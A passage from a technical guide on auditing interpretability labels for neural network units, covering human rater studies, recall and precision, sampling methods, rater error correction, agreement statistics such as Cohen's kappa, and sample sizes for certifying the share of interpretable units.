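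In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, other raters described the features in their own words, which provides some evidence on naming. The researchers used a language model that converts sentences into vectors to measure how similar the descriptions of each feature were. Networks whose features were easier to locate also received more similar descriptions (*r* = 0.82). But that correlation rests on six network averages, so it can't show that people who can locate a particular feature would also describe it alike. The researchers also found features that people could locate but not describe well, and others that people described confidently but wrongly. Of the six networks, raters were most confident on average about features from DINOv2, one of the foundation models, yet those features were the hardest to locate and their descriptions were the least alike.

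A forced-choice score can therefore support a fairly narrow claim. For example, the claim might be that attentive lay people who have seen nine images from each end of a unit's range can tell its top 200 images from its bottom 200 in 83% of trials, against a baseline of 60%. Testing a random sample of units against a pass mark could support a broader claim about the share of units with a recognisable pattern within a stated range of activation. Changing the range can affect the result more than changing the network does, so an auditor should choose the query images or at least fix their percentiles in advance.

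To certify a label, a study would have to test the label itself, for example by having new raters judge the same queries with the written label instead of the reference images. If people score 90% with the images and 65% with the label, the label leaves out much of what they were using in the images. Even if they scored equally well with both, the test would not show how often the unit fails to activate when the concept is present, because the researchers choose strong queries that activate the unit.

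## Choosing the inputs that raters see

Raters can find a label's mistakes only on the inputs they see. Most studies show them the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which are a tiny and unusual part of the data. For example, the top 20 images in a set of 50,000 are 0.04% of the set. A label can fit all 20 and still misdescribe how the unit responds to almost all the other images.

### Recall and precision

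A label can leave out inputs that activate a unit more weakly, as "cats" might for the neuron that also responds to car fronts and paws. It can also fit many inputs that don't activate the unit, as "numbers" does for the people-counting neuron.

Recall and precision measure these faults. Treat the label as a prediction that the unit is active wherever the labelled concept is present. Then:

- **Recall** is the share of inputs activating the unit that contain the concept.
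- **Precision** is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit.

Suppose 1,000 passages in a dataset activate the people-counting neuron, and 20,000 passages contain a number. The label "numbers" has a recall of 100%, because every passage that activates the neuron contains a number, but a precision of only 5%. Suppose also that 200 passages give the size of a crowd, and all of them activate the neuron. The label "crowd sizes" has a precision of 100% but a recall of only 20%. Both labels are wrong, yet each scores 100% on one of the two measures.

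Raters who check a label against top activations estimate only its recall on the strongest activations. This favours broad labels, since a label such as "text" would have perfect recall for every unit in a language model.

Precision and recall swap meanings if the unit is treated as a detector of the concept, which is natural for someone who wants to use it as a monitor. The detector's precision is then the label's recall, and vice versa. An auditor who reads that a label has "95% recall" should check which definition the developer used.

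### Two sanity checks

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, puts 19 existing methods for scoring labels into one mathematical framework and proposes two tests of the metrics they use. Both tests corrupt a record of which inputs contain the concept. The Missing Labels Test removes inputs that contain the concept from the record, and the Extra Labels Test adds inputs that don't. A trustworthy metric should give the corrupted record a lower score.

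An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, 100 of them contain the concept, and the unit has an activation of 1 on exactly those 100 and 0 on the rest. The label is therefore perfect. Now remove the concept from 50 of the 100 images or, separately, add it to 100 of the images that lack it:

| Metric | Correct record | 50 labels removed | 100 false labels added |
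|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it, counting ties as half. The mean activation difference is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on images without it. Both barely change when half the labels are missing, because the 50 wrongly unlabelled images are few compared with the 9,900 that really lack the concept. Recall does not change when the number of labels doubles, and only correlation falls in both tests.

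Oikarinen, Yan and Weng report that some commonly used evaluations, including recall, AUC and mean activation difference, fail their tests and are unreliable on their own. Recall and precision work as a pair because each detects the error that the other misses.

Another evaluation on their list tests a label on a mixture of top activations and random inputs. The random inputs mostly leave the unit silent, but few of them contain a rare concept. In the example, the corrupted record has 100 false labels among 9,900 silent images. A random draw of 20 silent images would include none of those 100 about 82% of the time, so a label with 50% precision would usually look perfect.

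An auditor can run both checks on any metric that a developer submits without collecting new ratings, as long as the developer also supplies the underlying labels.

### Other datasets and weaker activations

Top activations also depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that neurons in BERT, an older language model, could appear to represent one simple concept in one dataset and something different in another. They attributed this partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of the sentences possible in English.

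If a neuron responds to both dates and sports scores, its top activations will all be dates in a collection of history articles and all be scores in a collection of match reports. Raters who see only the first set would wrongly conclude that the neuron responds just to dates, and raters who see only the second would wrongly conclude that it responds just to scores. A developer with several datasets could also pick the one that gives the cleanest result. An auditor can guard against these problems by taking top activations from several datasets, including one that resembles the inputs the model will receive in use, and having separate raters label each set.

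Automated scores also depend on the choice of inputs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that the highest-scoring features changed with the choice of text and the sample of inputs, even though mean scores stayed stable. A stable average across datasets is therefore not enough for an audit that relies on particular units.

A study limited to one dataset can still include weaker activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a 512-neuron layer of a small language model, in their main analysis into 4,096 features. They wanted a description of when each feature is active that would make sense on diverse data, possibly including synthetic text written to test it. They sampled examples from the whole range of activation and had a blinded rater score them against a rubric. With a rubric rather than a single verdict,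 an auditor can see which requirement a unit failed.

Elhage and colleagues caution in their discussion of SoLU that a neuron may have a single meaning only when it fires strongly. Sampling the whole range of activations addresses this concern and lets researchers report recall separately for each band of activation. Suppose a label fits 95% of the inputs in the top tenth of a unit's activations and 40% of the rest. Its overall recall is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40%, or about 46%. A developer could still defend the label for strong activations, but a monitor that used it would need a high threshold. Raters' scores on the forced-choice task also fell sharply on less extreme images, so auditors should expect such differences between bands.

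Even a perfect sample of a unit's activations can't measure precision, because every input in it activates the unit.

### Marking where the concept is present

Raters can help measure both kinds of error if they label the inputs instead of judging the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues developed a procedure for this in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026). A rater sees a proposed label and 15 images, and selects the images that contain the concept. Raters don't see how strongly the neuron responded to each image, so they can't tell which answers would support the label.

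The team then calculates the correlation between the ratings and the neuron's activations. Let *a*ᵢ be the neuron's activation on image *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Subtract the mean from each and divide by the standard deviation to get *ā*ᵢ and *c̄*ᵢ. Over *N* images, the correlation is

ρ = (1/*N*) × (*ā*₁*c̄*₁ + *ā*₂*c̄*₂ + … + *ā*ₙ*c̄*ₙ), where the last term is for image *N*.

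An image raises the correlation if it has the concept and activates the neuron more than average, or lacks the concept and activates it less than average. Images that strongly activate the neuron without having the concept lower the correlation, as do images that have the concept but don't activate the neuron. Poor recall and poor precision therefore both reduce the score.

Correlation gives more weight to images with very strong activations, which have a large *ā*ᵢ, than to images with moderate ones. A label that describes only the strongest activations can therefore still score fairly well. A label is either present or absent, so it can't account for differences in activation strength among images that all contain the concept, and even a correct label will usually score below 1.

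The main obstacle is cost. The team used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and paid 6 cents, including Amazon's fee, for each task of 15 images, or 0.4 cents per rating. At that rate, three ratings of every image would cost $600 for one label of one neuron. The team estimated that evaluating a few thousand neurons could cost around $1 million.

### Which images to rate

Rating a random sample takes less work but works badly for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a random sample of 180 contains about two examples on average and has a 16% chance of containing none.

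The team therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. For this correlation, the sampling rule with the least random error draws each image with a probability proportional to the size of its contribution:

*q*\*(*x*ᵢ) ∝ |*ā*ᵢ*c̄*ᵢ|

Nobody can apply this rule directly, because *c̄*ᵢ is what the raters are supposed to find out. The procedure gets around this in three steps:

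1. SigLIP, a cheap model that estimates how well an image matches a piece of text, guesses whether each image contains the concept. These guesses replace *c̄*ᵢ in the rule and give a set of sampling probabilities, *q*ₛ.
2. The team mixes these with ordinary random sampling, under which every image has the same probability *p*. The final probability for each image is *q* = 0.8*q*ₛ + 0.2*p*.
3. After the raters have labelled the sample, the team multiplies each image's contribution by *p*/*q*. An image that was ten times as likely to enter the sample as under random sampling counts for a tenth as much.

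Without the random part of the mixture, an image that SigLIP mistakenly gave a very low score might never reach a rater, and no correction could make up for its absence. Since *q* is never less than 0.2*p*, every image has some chance of selection and no weight can exceed 5.

This method needs about one-thirteenth as many inputs as random sampling for the same accuracy, but the reduction depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. In a simulation with 180 inputs and no rater error, the method reduced the average relative error in the correlation from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts on which SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was still 27%. Auditors often care most about unusual concepts, which a lightweight detector is likely to detect poorly, so they shouldn't count on a thirteenfold reduction.

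If no suitable detector exists, a study can choose inputs from the activations alone. The team tried drawing images mainly in proportion to the square of *ā*ᵢ, which worked much better than random sampling but not as well as using SigLIP. This method could be useful for language models, but a study would still have too few inputs that contain a rare concept and do not activate the unit, which are needed to detect poor precision.

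### Rare concepts and careless raters

The workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made errors about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, an error rate like that produces far more false positives than true positives, because nearly all the images lack the concept and any error on those images is a false positive.

Consider a concept that appears in 1% of 50,000 images, so 500 images contain it and 49,500 do not. One rater who labelled them all with a 23% error rate would correctly mark 385 of the 500 and wrongly mark 11,385 of the others. Only about 3% of the marked images would contain the concept. Taking the majority of three independent raters reduces the error rate from 23% to about 13%, which helps less than one might hope:

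| Ratings per image | True positives | False positives | Marked images that contain the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, 23% error | 385 | 11,385 | 3.3% |
| Majority of three, 23% error | 433 | 6,651 | 6.1% |
| One rater, 13% error | 435 | 6,435 | 6.3% |
| Majority of three, 13% error | 477 | 2,292 | 17.2% |

One rater with a 13% error rate is about as accurate as three with a 23% error rate. A study of rare concepts may therefore benefit more from training or selecting raters than from hiring more. Even three raters with a 13% error rate would produce almost five false positives for every true positive.

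A majority vote also throws away information. It treats two votes out of three the same as three out of three, and takes no account of how rare the concept is. The team replaced it with Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a prior probability that the concept is present. Suppose *r* out of *m* raters say yes, each rater errs with probability *η*, and the prior is *β*. If the concept is present, the probability of those votes is *L*₁ = (1 − *η*)^*r* × *η*^(*m* − *r*). If it is absent, the probability is *L*₀ = *η*^*r* × (1 − *η*)^(*m* − *r*). The probability that the concept is present, given the votes, is then

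*βL*₁ / (*βL*₁ + (1 − *β*)*L*₀).

When the team relied on human ratings alone, it used a prior of 5% for every image. With that prior and *η* = 23%, three yes votes give a 66% probability that the concept is present. Two yes votes give only 15%, although a majority vote would have recorded the concept as present. One yes vote gives about 1.5%, and none gives about 0.1%. The team used these probabilities in the correlation instead of the ones and zeros.

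For example, if a neuron responds equally strongly to all 500 images with the concept and to no others, the true correlation is 1. If raters labelled all 50,000 images and were equally likely to err on each, the measured correlation would be about 0.13 with one rater, 0.21 with the majority vote of three, and 0.35 when Bayes' rule is used to combine the three votes. Even with Bayes' rule, a perfect label could get a score that looks poor.

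Real raters probably make fewer mistakes on images that obviously lack the concept, so the true loss should be smaller. The team checked its procedure on ten neurons for which ImageNet's labels supplied the right answers, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. From this test, it expected that using three raters and 180 images would give a relative error of around 25% in the correlation. That error is acceptable for comparing averages over many neurons, but when certifying one neuron, a reported correlation of 0.40 could easily mean a true value of 0.30 or 0.50.

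The calculation with Bayes' rule also treats raters' mistakes as independent. If an image is ambiguous or a label is vague, raters may all make the same mistake, and the calculation will overstate the certainty of the result. The team tried letting the error rate vary between images, but this did slightly worse than using a single rate.

### When the prior comes from a model

The team's preferred version used SigLIP to set a separate prior for each image, which reduced the expected error from about 25% to 20%. The resulting score mixes human and machine judgement, and SigLIP's prior can outweigh the majority of raters. If SigLIP gives a 90% probability that the concept is present and two of three raters say that it is absent, the formula still gives a 73% probability that it is present. An auditor who wants human ratings as a check on automated methods should also ask for the scores without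 SigLIP's prior.

The choice of prior affected the results of the main study. It compared five methods of writing labels on 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Three raters labelled 180 images for each of the 1,000 pairs of neuron and label. The table gives the mean correlation for each method, first with the same prior for every image and then with SigLIP's:

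| Method | ResNet-50, same prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, same prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD, which use language models to write labels, did no better than simpler methods. The team attributes this partly to the two methods' focus on strongly activating images, which makes their labels too specific. If so, the result is an example of labels written from top activations failing on other images. But crowdworkers may also have trouble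 recognising the more complex concepts in such labels, which would lower the labels' scores even if the labels were right.

The size of the winner's lead is less certain. The study's version of Linear Explanations also used SigLIP, so a SigLIP prior may have favoured it. With the same prior for every image, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). Switching from SigLIP's prior to this one also changed the order of the other methods, and moved MAIA from third to last on ViT-B/16.

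### Costs and low scores

The study cost $2,160, or $2.16 per neuron-label pair. The team estimates that random sampling with majority voting would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy, roughly forty times as much. Choosing the images accounts for a factor of about 13 in this saving, and pooling the ratings for a factor of about 3. A preprint instead reported two raters, 90 images per neuron and a total cost of $720. The work also appeared at a 2025 workshop as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, so a developer who cites the method should say which version they followed.

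At $2.16 each, labels for a random sample of 1,000 units would cost about as much as the whole study did, which is affordable for an audit. The price is based on workers spending about 15 seconds on 15 images, which is plausible for photographs but not for passages of text. It does not include the cost of writing the labels.

The best methods reached mean correlations of only about 0.2. A score may be this low because the label is wrong, the raters made too many mistakes, or no short label fits the neuron. One ResNet-50 neuron in the study activates for both trains and invertebrates, so neither word alone could score well. By contrast, a ViT-B/16 neuron that seems to activate only for Alpine ibex and similar mountain goats had a label with a correlation above 0.5. An auditor can separate some of these cases by collecting more ratings for a few low-scoring units, which reduces rater error,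 and by trying labels that join two concepts with "or". If "trains or invertebrates" scores much better than either word alone, rater error was not the main reason for the low scores.

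## Measuring how far raters agree

When nobody knows the right answers, researchers cannot count raters' mistakes, but they can measure how often raters disagree if at least two of them judge some of the same units without seeing each other's verdicts. An auditor has to know which agreement statistic the developer used, because the same verdicts can look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

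### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of units on which two raters give the same verdict. It is high whenever both raters give almost every unit one particular verdict, such as a pass, even if neither has looked at the units. Two people who each pass a random 90% of units will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

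κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater handed out the same number of each verdict at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Consider two pairs of raters who each judge 100 units and agree on 90:

| | Even split | Mostly yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 45 | 85 |
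| Both raters say no | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the "mostly yes" study, the two raters each fail ten units, but they agree on only five of them. Half the units that one rater fails pass with the other, so an auditor could not use the verdicts to list the uninterpretable units. The verdicts are more useful for estimating the share of interpretable units, since both raters put it at 90%.

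Kappa depends on the mix of units as well as on the raters. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of units correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa will be about 0.81 if half the units are interpretable, but about 0.45 if 95% are. A low kappa therefore does not always mean the raters were careless, and a developer can raise kappa by choosing a sample with plenty of obviously clear and obviously unclear units. A popular scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 calls values of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values above 0.80 "almost perfect", but it does not adjust for the mix of units.

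An uneven mix of yes and no ratings also makes kappa less precise. With 100 units, the 95% interval is roughly 0.68 to 0.92 for the even split and 0.16 to 0.73 for the "mostly yes" study. The "mostly yes" study would need about 600 units to be as precise as the even split is with 100.

### How strictness limits kappa

Two raters with different pass rates cannot reach a kappa of 1. Suppose one rater passes 20% of the units and another passes 40%, like the strict rater and either of the others in the SoLU experiment. As calculated earlier, they can agree on at most 80% of the units, and they would agree on about 56% if their verdicts were unrelated. Their highest possible kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.55, even if they rank the units in the same order.

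For these raters, who passed 20% and 40% of the units, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that nearly all their disagreement came from one being stricter than the other. If each rater had instead passed 30 of 100 units, the same kappa would mean that they agreed on only about 20 of those 30, and changing their cut-offs would not fix that. Developers should therefore report each rater's pass rate and the highest kappa those rates allow. Even when kappa is close to that maximum, auditors estimating the share of interpretable units would still have to choose between 20% and 40%.

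### More raters and finer scales

Cohen's kappa works for two raters and unordered verdicts. Four related statistics cover most other designs.

Weighted kappa counts near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement. On a scale of no, maybe and yes, "maybe" against "yes" counts as half an agreement with linear weights and three quarters with quadratic weights. On a five-point scale, scores one point apart count as 75% of an agreement with linear weights and 94% with quadratic weights. The choice of weights can change the result a good deal, so a developer should choose them before seeing the data.

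Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It measures agreement as the share of rater pairs who agree on a unit, averaged over units. It calculates chance agreement from all raters' pooled verdicts, not from each rater's own pass rate, so it suits studies in which different people judge different units. It also treats differences in strictness as disagreement. For the raters who pass 20% and 40%, its maximum is 0.52, compared with 0.55 for Cohen's kappa.

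Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same unit, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole study. Distance here measures disagreement, and the analyst can choose a distance that suits the scale. Alpha also works with missing ratings, which makes it useful when some raters drop out.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. The version that measures absolute agreement divides the variance between units by the total variance, which also includes the variance between raters' averages (their strictness) and the residual variance. Leaving the variance between raters' averages out of the total gives a measure of consistency, which differences in strictness do not affect.

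| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered verdicts | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered verdicts | Weighted kappa |
| Same number of raters for each unit, unordered verdicts | Fleiss' kappa |
| Varying numbers of ratings per unit, any scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores | ICC |

An ICC can measure the reliability of one rater's scores or of the average of several raters' scores. Averaging cancels out some of the noise, so the ICC for the average is higher. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the same ratings of one system gave an average ICC of 0.07 for a single evaluator and 0.38 for the mean of nine. An auditor should check which kind of ICC a developer has quoted.

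### Confirming other people's labels

Some of the older figures come from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which tested whether a program's labels for the channels of AlexNet, an early image network, were as good as labels written by people. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a longer account of the same work.

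Three people looked at each channel's top image patches, and each wrote a short phrase and said how confident they were. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if all three disagreed. Raters then said whether the phrase was valid, and the researchers counted the channel as interpretable if the raters said it was. A second group of raters looked at 15 images with the strongest patches highlighted and said whether the phrase described most of them.

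| Layer | Channels | Interpretable | Human phrases that the second group confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 82% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 76% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 83% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 82% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 91% |

The last column, which Bau and colleagues call "human consistency", measures how often a second group of raters confirmed phrases that earlier raters had already accepted, so it doesn't measure agreement across all channels. In the fifth layer, the second group confirmed 91% of 194 phrases, or about 177, and the other 62 channels were not counted. Kappa for the layer would be about 0.83 if the second group had rejected the phrases for all 62, but 0 if it had accepted 91% of them. The figures also leave out any disagreement among the three people who wrote the phrases, because only one phrase per channel went forward.

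Raters confirmed between 37% (first layer) and 71% (fifth layer) of the program's labels. The 91% for human phrases is a more useful ceiling for that 71% than 100% is.

Bau and colleagues suggest that people agree better on objects and parts than on shapes and textures. The breakdown in the longer paper supports this only weakly, and the layer seems to matter more than the kind of concept. In the first layer, raters confirmed 68% of the phrases for texture channels, but there were only 19 such channels. In the fifth layer, they confirmed 96% for texture channels and 90% for object channels.

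### Scores within one point of each other

A developer with a low kappa may prefer to report how often scores are within one point of each other, as *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* does. For each of two image networks, nine evaluators scored a system's answers from 1 to 5. Fleiss' kappa averaged −0.02 for one network and −0.01 for the other, while 78% and 76% of pairs of scores were within one point. The paper describes this as strong practical agreement and attributes the low kappa to differences in expertise.

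Chance alone would produce much of that 78%. Two people picking scores from 1 to 5 at random would come within one point of each other 52% of the time, since 13 of the 25 possible pairs are that close. These evaluators' scores averaged about 4, which leaves less room to differ. Suppose 2% of scores were 1, 6% were 2, 15% were 3, 44% were 4 and 33% were 5. The average would be 4.0, and two scores drawn at random would match exactly 33% of the time and come within one point 77% of the time. The study's figures for that network were 32% and 78%.

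The 77% depends on an assumed spread of scores, and the real spread may have been different. The paper's values for Krippendorff's alpha, 0.02 and −0.01, lead to the same conclusion without that assumption. They mean that two evaluators' scores for the same answer were about as far apart as two scores picked at random from the study.

Differences in expertise don't seem large enough to explain this. Beginners' ratings averaged 0.41 points higher than experts' for one network and 0.65 points higher for the other. With the spread assumed above, the gaps between beginners, intermediates and experts account for about 4% and 8% of the variance in scores, so removing them would barely change the ICC. Individual evaluators may have differed more than these three groups did, and the consistency version of the ICC would show whether that mattered.

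The paper also argues that evaluators agreed on which of the seven qualities were strongest. Its evidence is Kendall's W, which measures how similar several rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1. W was 0.26 for one network and 0.08 for the other. Nine random rankings would average 0.11, so there was some agreement only for the first network.

Agreement may also have been low because the answers were all about equally good. In that case, most of the variation in scores would be noise, and every chance-corrected statistic would be close to zero. Adding some deliberately bad answers would test this. If evaluators agreed that those were bad, they could at least tell poor answers from acceptable ones.

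### Judging with and without an answer key

Agreement is much higher in studies that give raters something definite to compare. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language models can explain circuits, which are groups of components that perform a task together. They used small networks designed so that each component's role was known. A language model described each component's role and planned an experiment to test the description. Two graduate students then rated the descriptions as correct, partial or wrong, and the plans as sound, partial or unsound, without knowing which model had written them.

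In the first round, with 110 descriptions and 110 plans from two models, the students' linearly weighted kappa was 0.80 for descriptions but only 0.46 for plans. In a later round, with 68 of each from four models, the values were 0.83 and 0.37. When rating descriptions, the students could see the component's true role, so they only had to decide whether two texts meant the same thing. They had no reference answer for the plans. This probably explains part of the gap, although experiments may also be harder to judge than descriptions. Raters who work from a unit's top activations have no reference answer either, so this study is not good evidence that their agreement would reach 0.80 in an audit.

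Liu and colleagues showed two researchers a finished interpretation of each feature, including how its inputs related to its effect on the model's output, and asked them to rate how plausible it was. This was less help than an answer key but more than a page of snippets. Kappa was 0.83 for pass-or-fail verdicts and 0.58 for classifying the relation as Equivalent (the same concept), Shift (different but connected concepts) or Break (no clear connection). With only 40 features, the 95% intervals are wide, about 0.64 to 1 for the verdicts and 0.4 to 0.8 for the relation.

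The choice of sample probably raised the higher kappa. Liu and colleagues deliberately included features with low, middle and high automated scores, and the agreement figures imply that each researcher gave the more common verdict to about two thirds of them. In the full experiment, 80% of 250 features passed all three automated tests, so a random sample would probably have contained more clear passes. If each researcher had passed 90% of the features and they had still agreed on 92.5%, kappa would have been 0.58.

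The researchers seem to have drawn the boundaries between Equivalent, Shift and Break in different places, which may explain the lower figure. Raw agreement on the relation was 70%, so a kappa of 0.58 implies chance agreement of about 29%. Two people who used three labels in the same proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so the researchers must have used the labels in different proportions.

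### Why the figures can't be averaged

Putting the results side by side, along with the earlier ones from Kim and colleagues, shows how little they have in common:

| Study | What people judged | Raters | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Whether an accepted phrase fits a channel | Crowdworkers | 882 channels | 76% to 91% confirmed |
| *Representation as a Bottleneck* | Quality of a system's answers | Nine per network | 612 evaluations | Fleiss' kappa −0.02 and −0.01 |
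| Liu and colleagues | Whether an interpretation is plausible | Two researchers | 40 features | Cohen's kappa 0.83 |
| Liu and colleagues | How inputs relate to outputs | Two researchers | 40 features | Cohen's kappa 0.58 |
| Khan and colleagues | Whether a description matches the known role | Two students | 110 descriptions | Weighted kappa 0.80 |
| Khan and colleagues | Whether a plan tests an idea | Two students | 110 plans | Weighted kappa 0.46 |
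| Kim and colleagues | What category a feature belongs in | Three experts | 33 features | Cohen's kappa 0.48 to 0.66 |

An average of these numbers would not describe any one question, group of raters or population of units. Even the kappas are not directly comparable, because they use different weights and come from samples with different mixes of good and bad items. The mix alone can matter a lot, as the example of raters who are right 95% of the time shows. An auditor can use the table to see what level of agreement is possible under certain conditions, but not to fill in a missing figure for another study.

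The table also has an important gap, because none of its rows covers the basic task of looking at a unit's top activations and deciding whether they have anything in common. Four of the studies described earlier collected such verdicts on neurons or features (one by Elhage and colleagues, one by Kissane and colleagues, and two by Rajamanoharan and colleagues), but none reported chance-corrected agreement for them. In two of the four, agreement could not be calculated, because the Gated autoencoder study had only one rater per feature and Kissane's two raters worked together. Four studies are too few to show how common this is in the field.

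Barez and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic, and having several people write their own interpretations of the same feature. A study can do this with little extra work by giving every rater the same random sample of 100 units and dividing the rest among them. The auditor should ask for the full table of joint verdicts on the shared units, since anyone can use it to calculate pass rates, kappa and the maximum possible kappa.

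### Strictness, wording and substance

Raters who disagree may have different standards, use different words for the same idea, or believe different things about the unit. Each cause needs a different remedy, and we can't distinguish them from kappa alone.

When one rater is more lenient than the other, the lenient rater says yes in most of their disagreements. In the "mostly yes" example, each rater said yes in five of the ten disagreements, so moving one rater's cut-off would not help. When strictness is the problem, raters can practise on borderline examples before they start. They can also count the snippets that fit, as suggested earlier, so that the analyst can apply one cut-off to everybody.

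Khan and colleagues handled disagreement by taking the lower of the two scores, which they say rules out the subjectivity. This makes the results stricter, but it lets the harsher rater decide every disputed item. With one rater passing 20% of units and the other 40%, the combined pass rate would be 20% if the raters ranked the units identically and 8% if their verdicts were unrelated. The reported pass rate would therefore depend on how well the raters agreed, and adding a third rater could lower it but not raise it.

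Raters who write their own labels may describe the same thing in different words. If one writes "dates" and another writes "days and months", a program that looks for identical labels will count this as a disagreement. Researchers can avoid the problem by offering a fixed list of labels, though the right one may not be on it. Otherwise, they can give each label to a new rater, who marks the inputs it fits. If the two sets of marks match, the labels differ only in wording.

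If the sets don't match, the raters disagree about what the unit does, though this can look like a difference in wording. Zhou and colleagues show a channel that people labelled "horizontal lines" and the program labelled "crosswalk". Both labels fit a photograph of a crosswalk, but only "horizontal lines" fits a photograph of window blinds. Discussion or a majority vote might produce agreement on the wrong label. It is better to collect inputs that fit only one label and measure the unit's activation on them. If the channel responds to blinds as strongly as to crosswalks, "crosswalk" is too narrow.

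## Estimating the share of units that can be certified

A certified share is the proportion of units that pass a stated test of interpretability, reported with its margin of error. The margin has to allow for chance in the choice of units and for raters who pass or fail units wrongly. A larger sample of units reduces the error from chance but not the error from raters, which depends on mistake rates that are hard to measure.

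### Which units count

An estimate of the share of units that can be certified should list the units it covers, which rarely include the whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the very first convolution layers of their image networks and sampled only the feedforward layers in vision transformers, so their scores don't cover the other parts.

The estimate also depends on how each layer is weighted. Suppose 80% of units are interpretable in a layer of 100, and 40% in a layer of 900. The average of the two layers' shares is 60%, but the share of all units is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40%, or 44%. Either figure can be useful if the developer says which it is.

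Units that never fire need their own category. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They counted a feature as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

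Some dead features may only be rare. A feature that fires once per 100 million tokens on average has a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. An auditor looking for unusual concepts should list such features as unrated rather than drop them from the population.

One concept can have several features, so the share of features can also differ from the share of concepts. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Counting features in the largest one gives San Francisco eleven times the weight of a concept with one feature.

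### How many units to rate

If 21 of 60 randomly chosen units pass, the estimated share is 35%, close to what Elhage and colleagues reported for ordinary neurons from samples of that size. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share that passed, *n* is the number of units, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 24% to 48%. An auditor could not tell from this sample whether a quarter of the units would pass or nearly half.

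With the same pass rate, 400 units would give an interval of 30% to 40%, and 1,000 units would give 32% to 38%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many units. The size of the population hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 60 units estimates the share about as precisely for 4 million features as for 4,000.

A sample designed to compare networks may be too small to certify a single network. Zimmermann and colleagues based their sample size on a pilot study with members of their own lab, in which two networks differed by 10 percentage points with a standard deviation of 15. They calculated that they needed 86 units per network to detect a difference of that size. They used 84 so that 30 answers per unit could be divided evenly among 63 people giving 40 answers each. If half of 84 units passed a test, the certified share would have a margin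 of error of almost 11 percentage points either way.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Sensitivity is the probability that a rater passes a unit that is interpretable. Specificity is the probability that a rater fails a unit that is not. (In the earlier formula for comparing two models, *h* was the sensitivity and *e* was 1 minus the specificity.)

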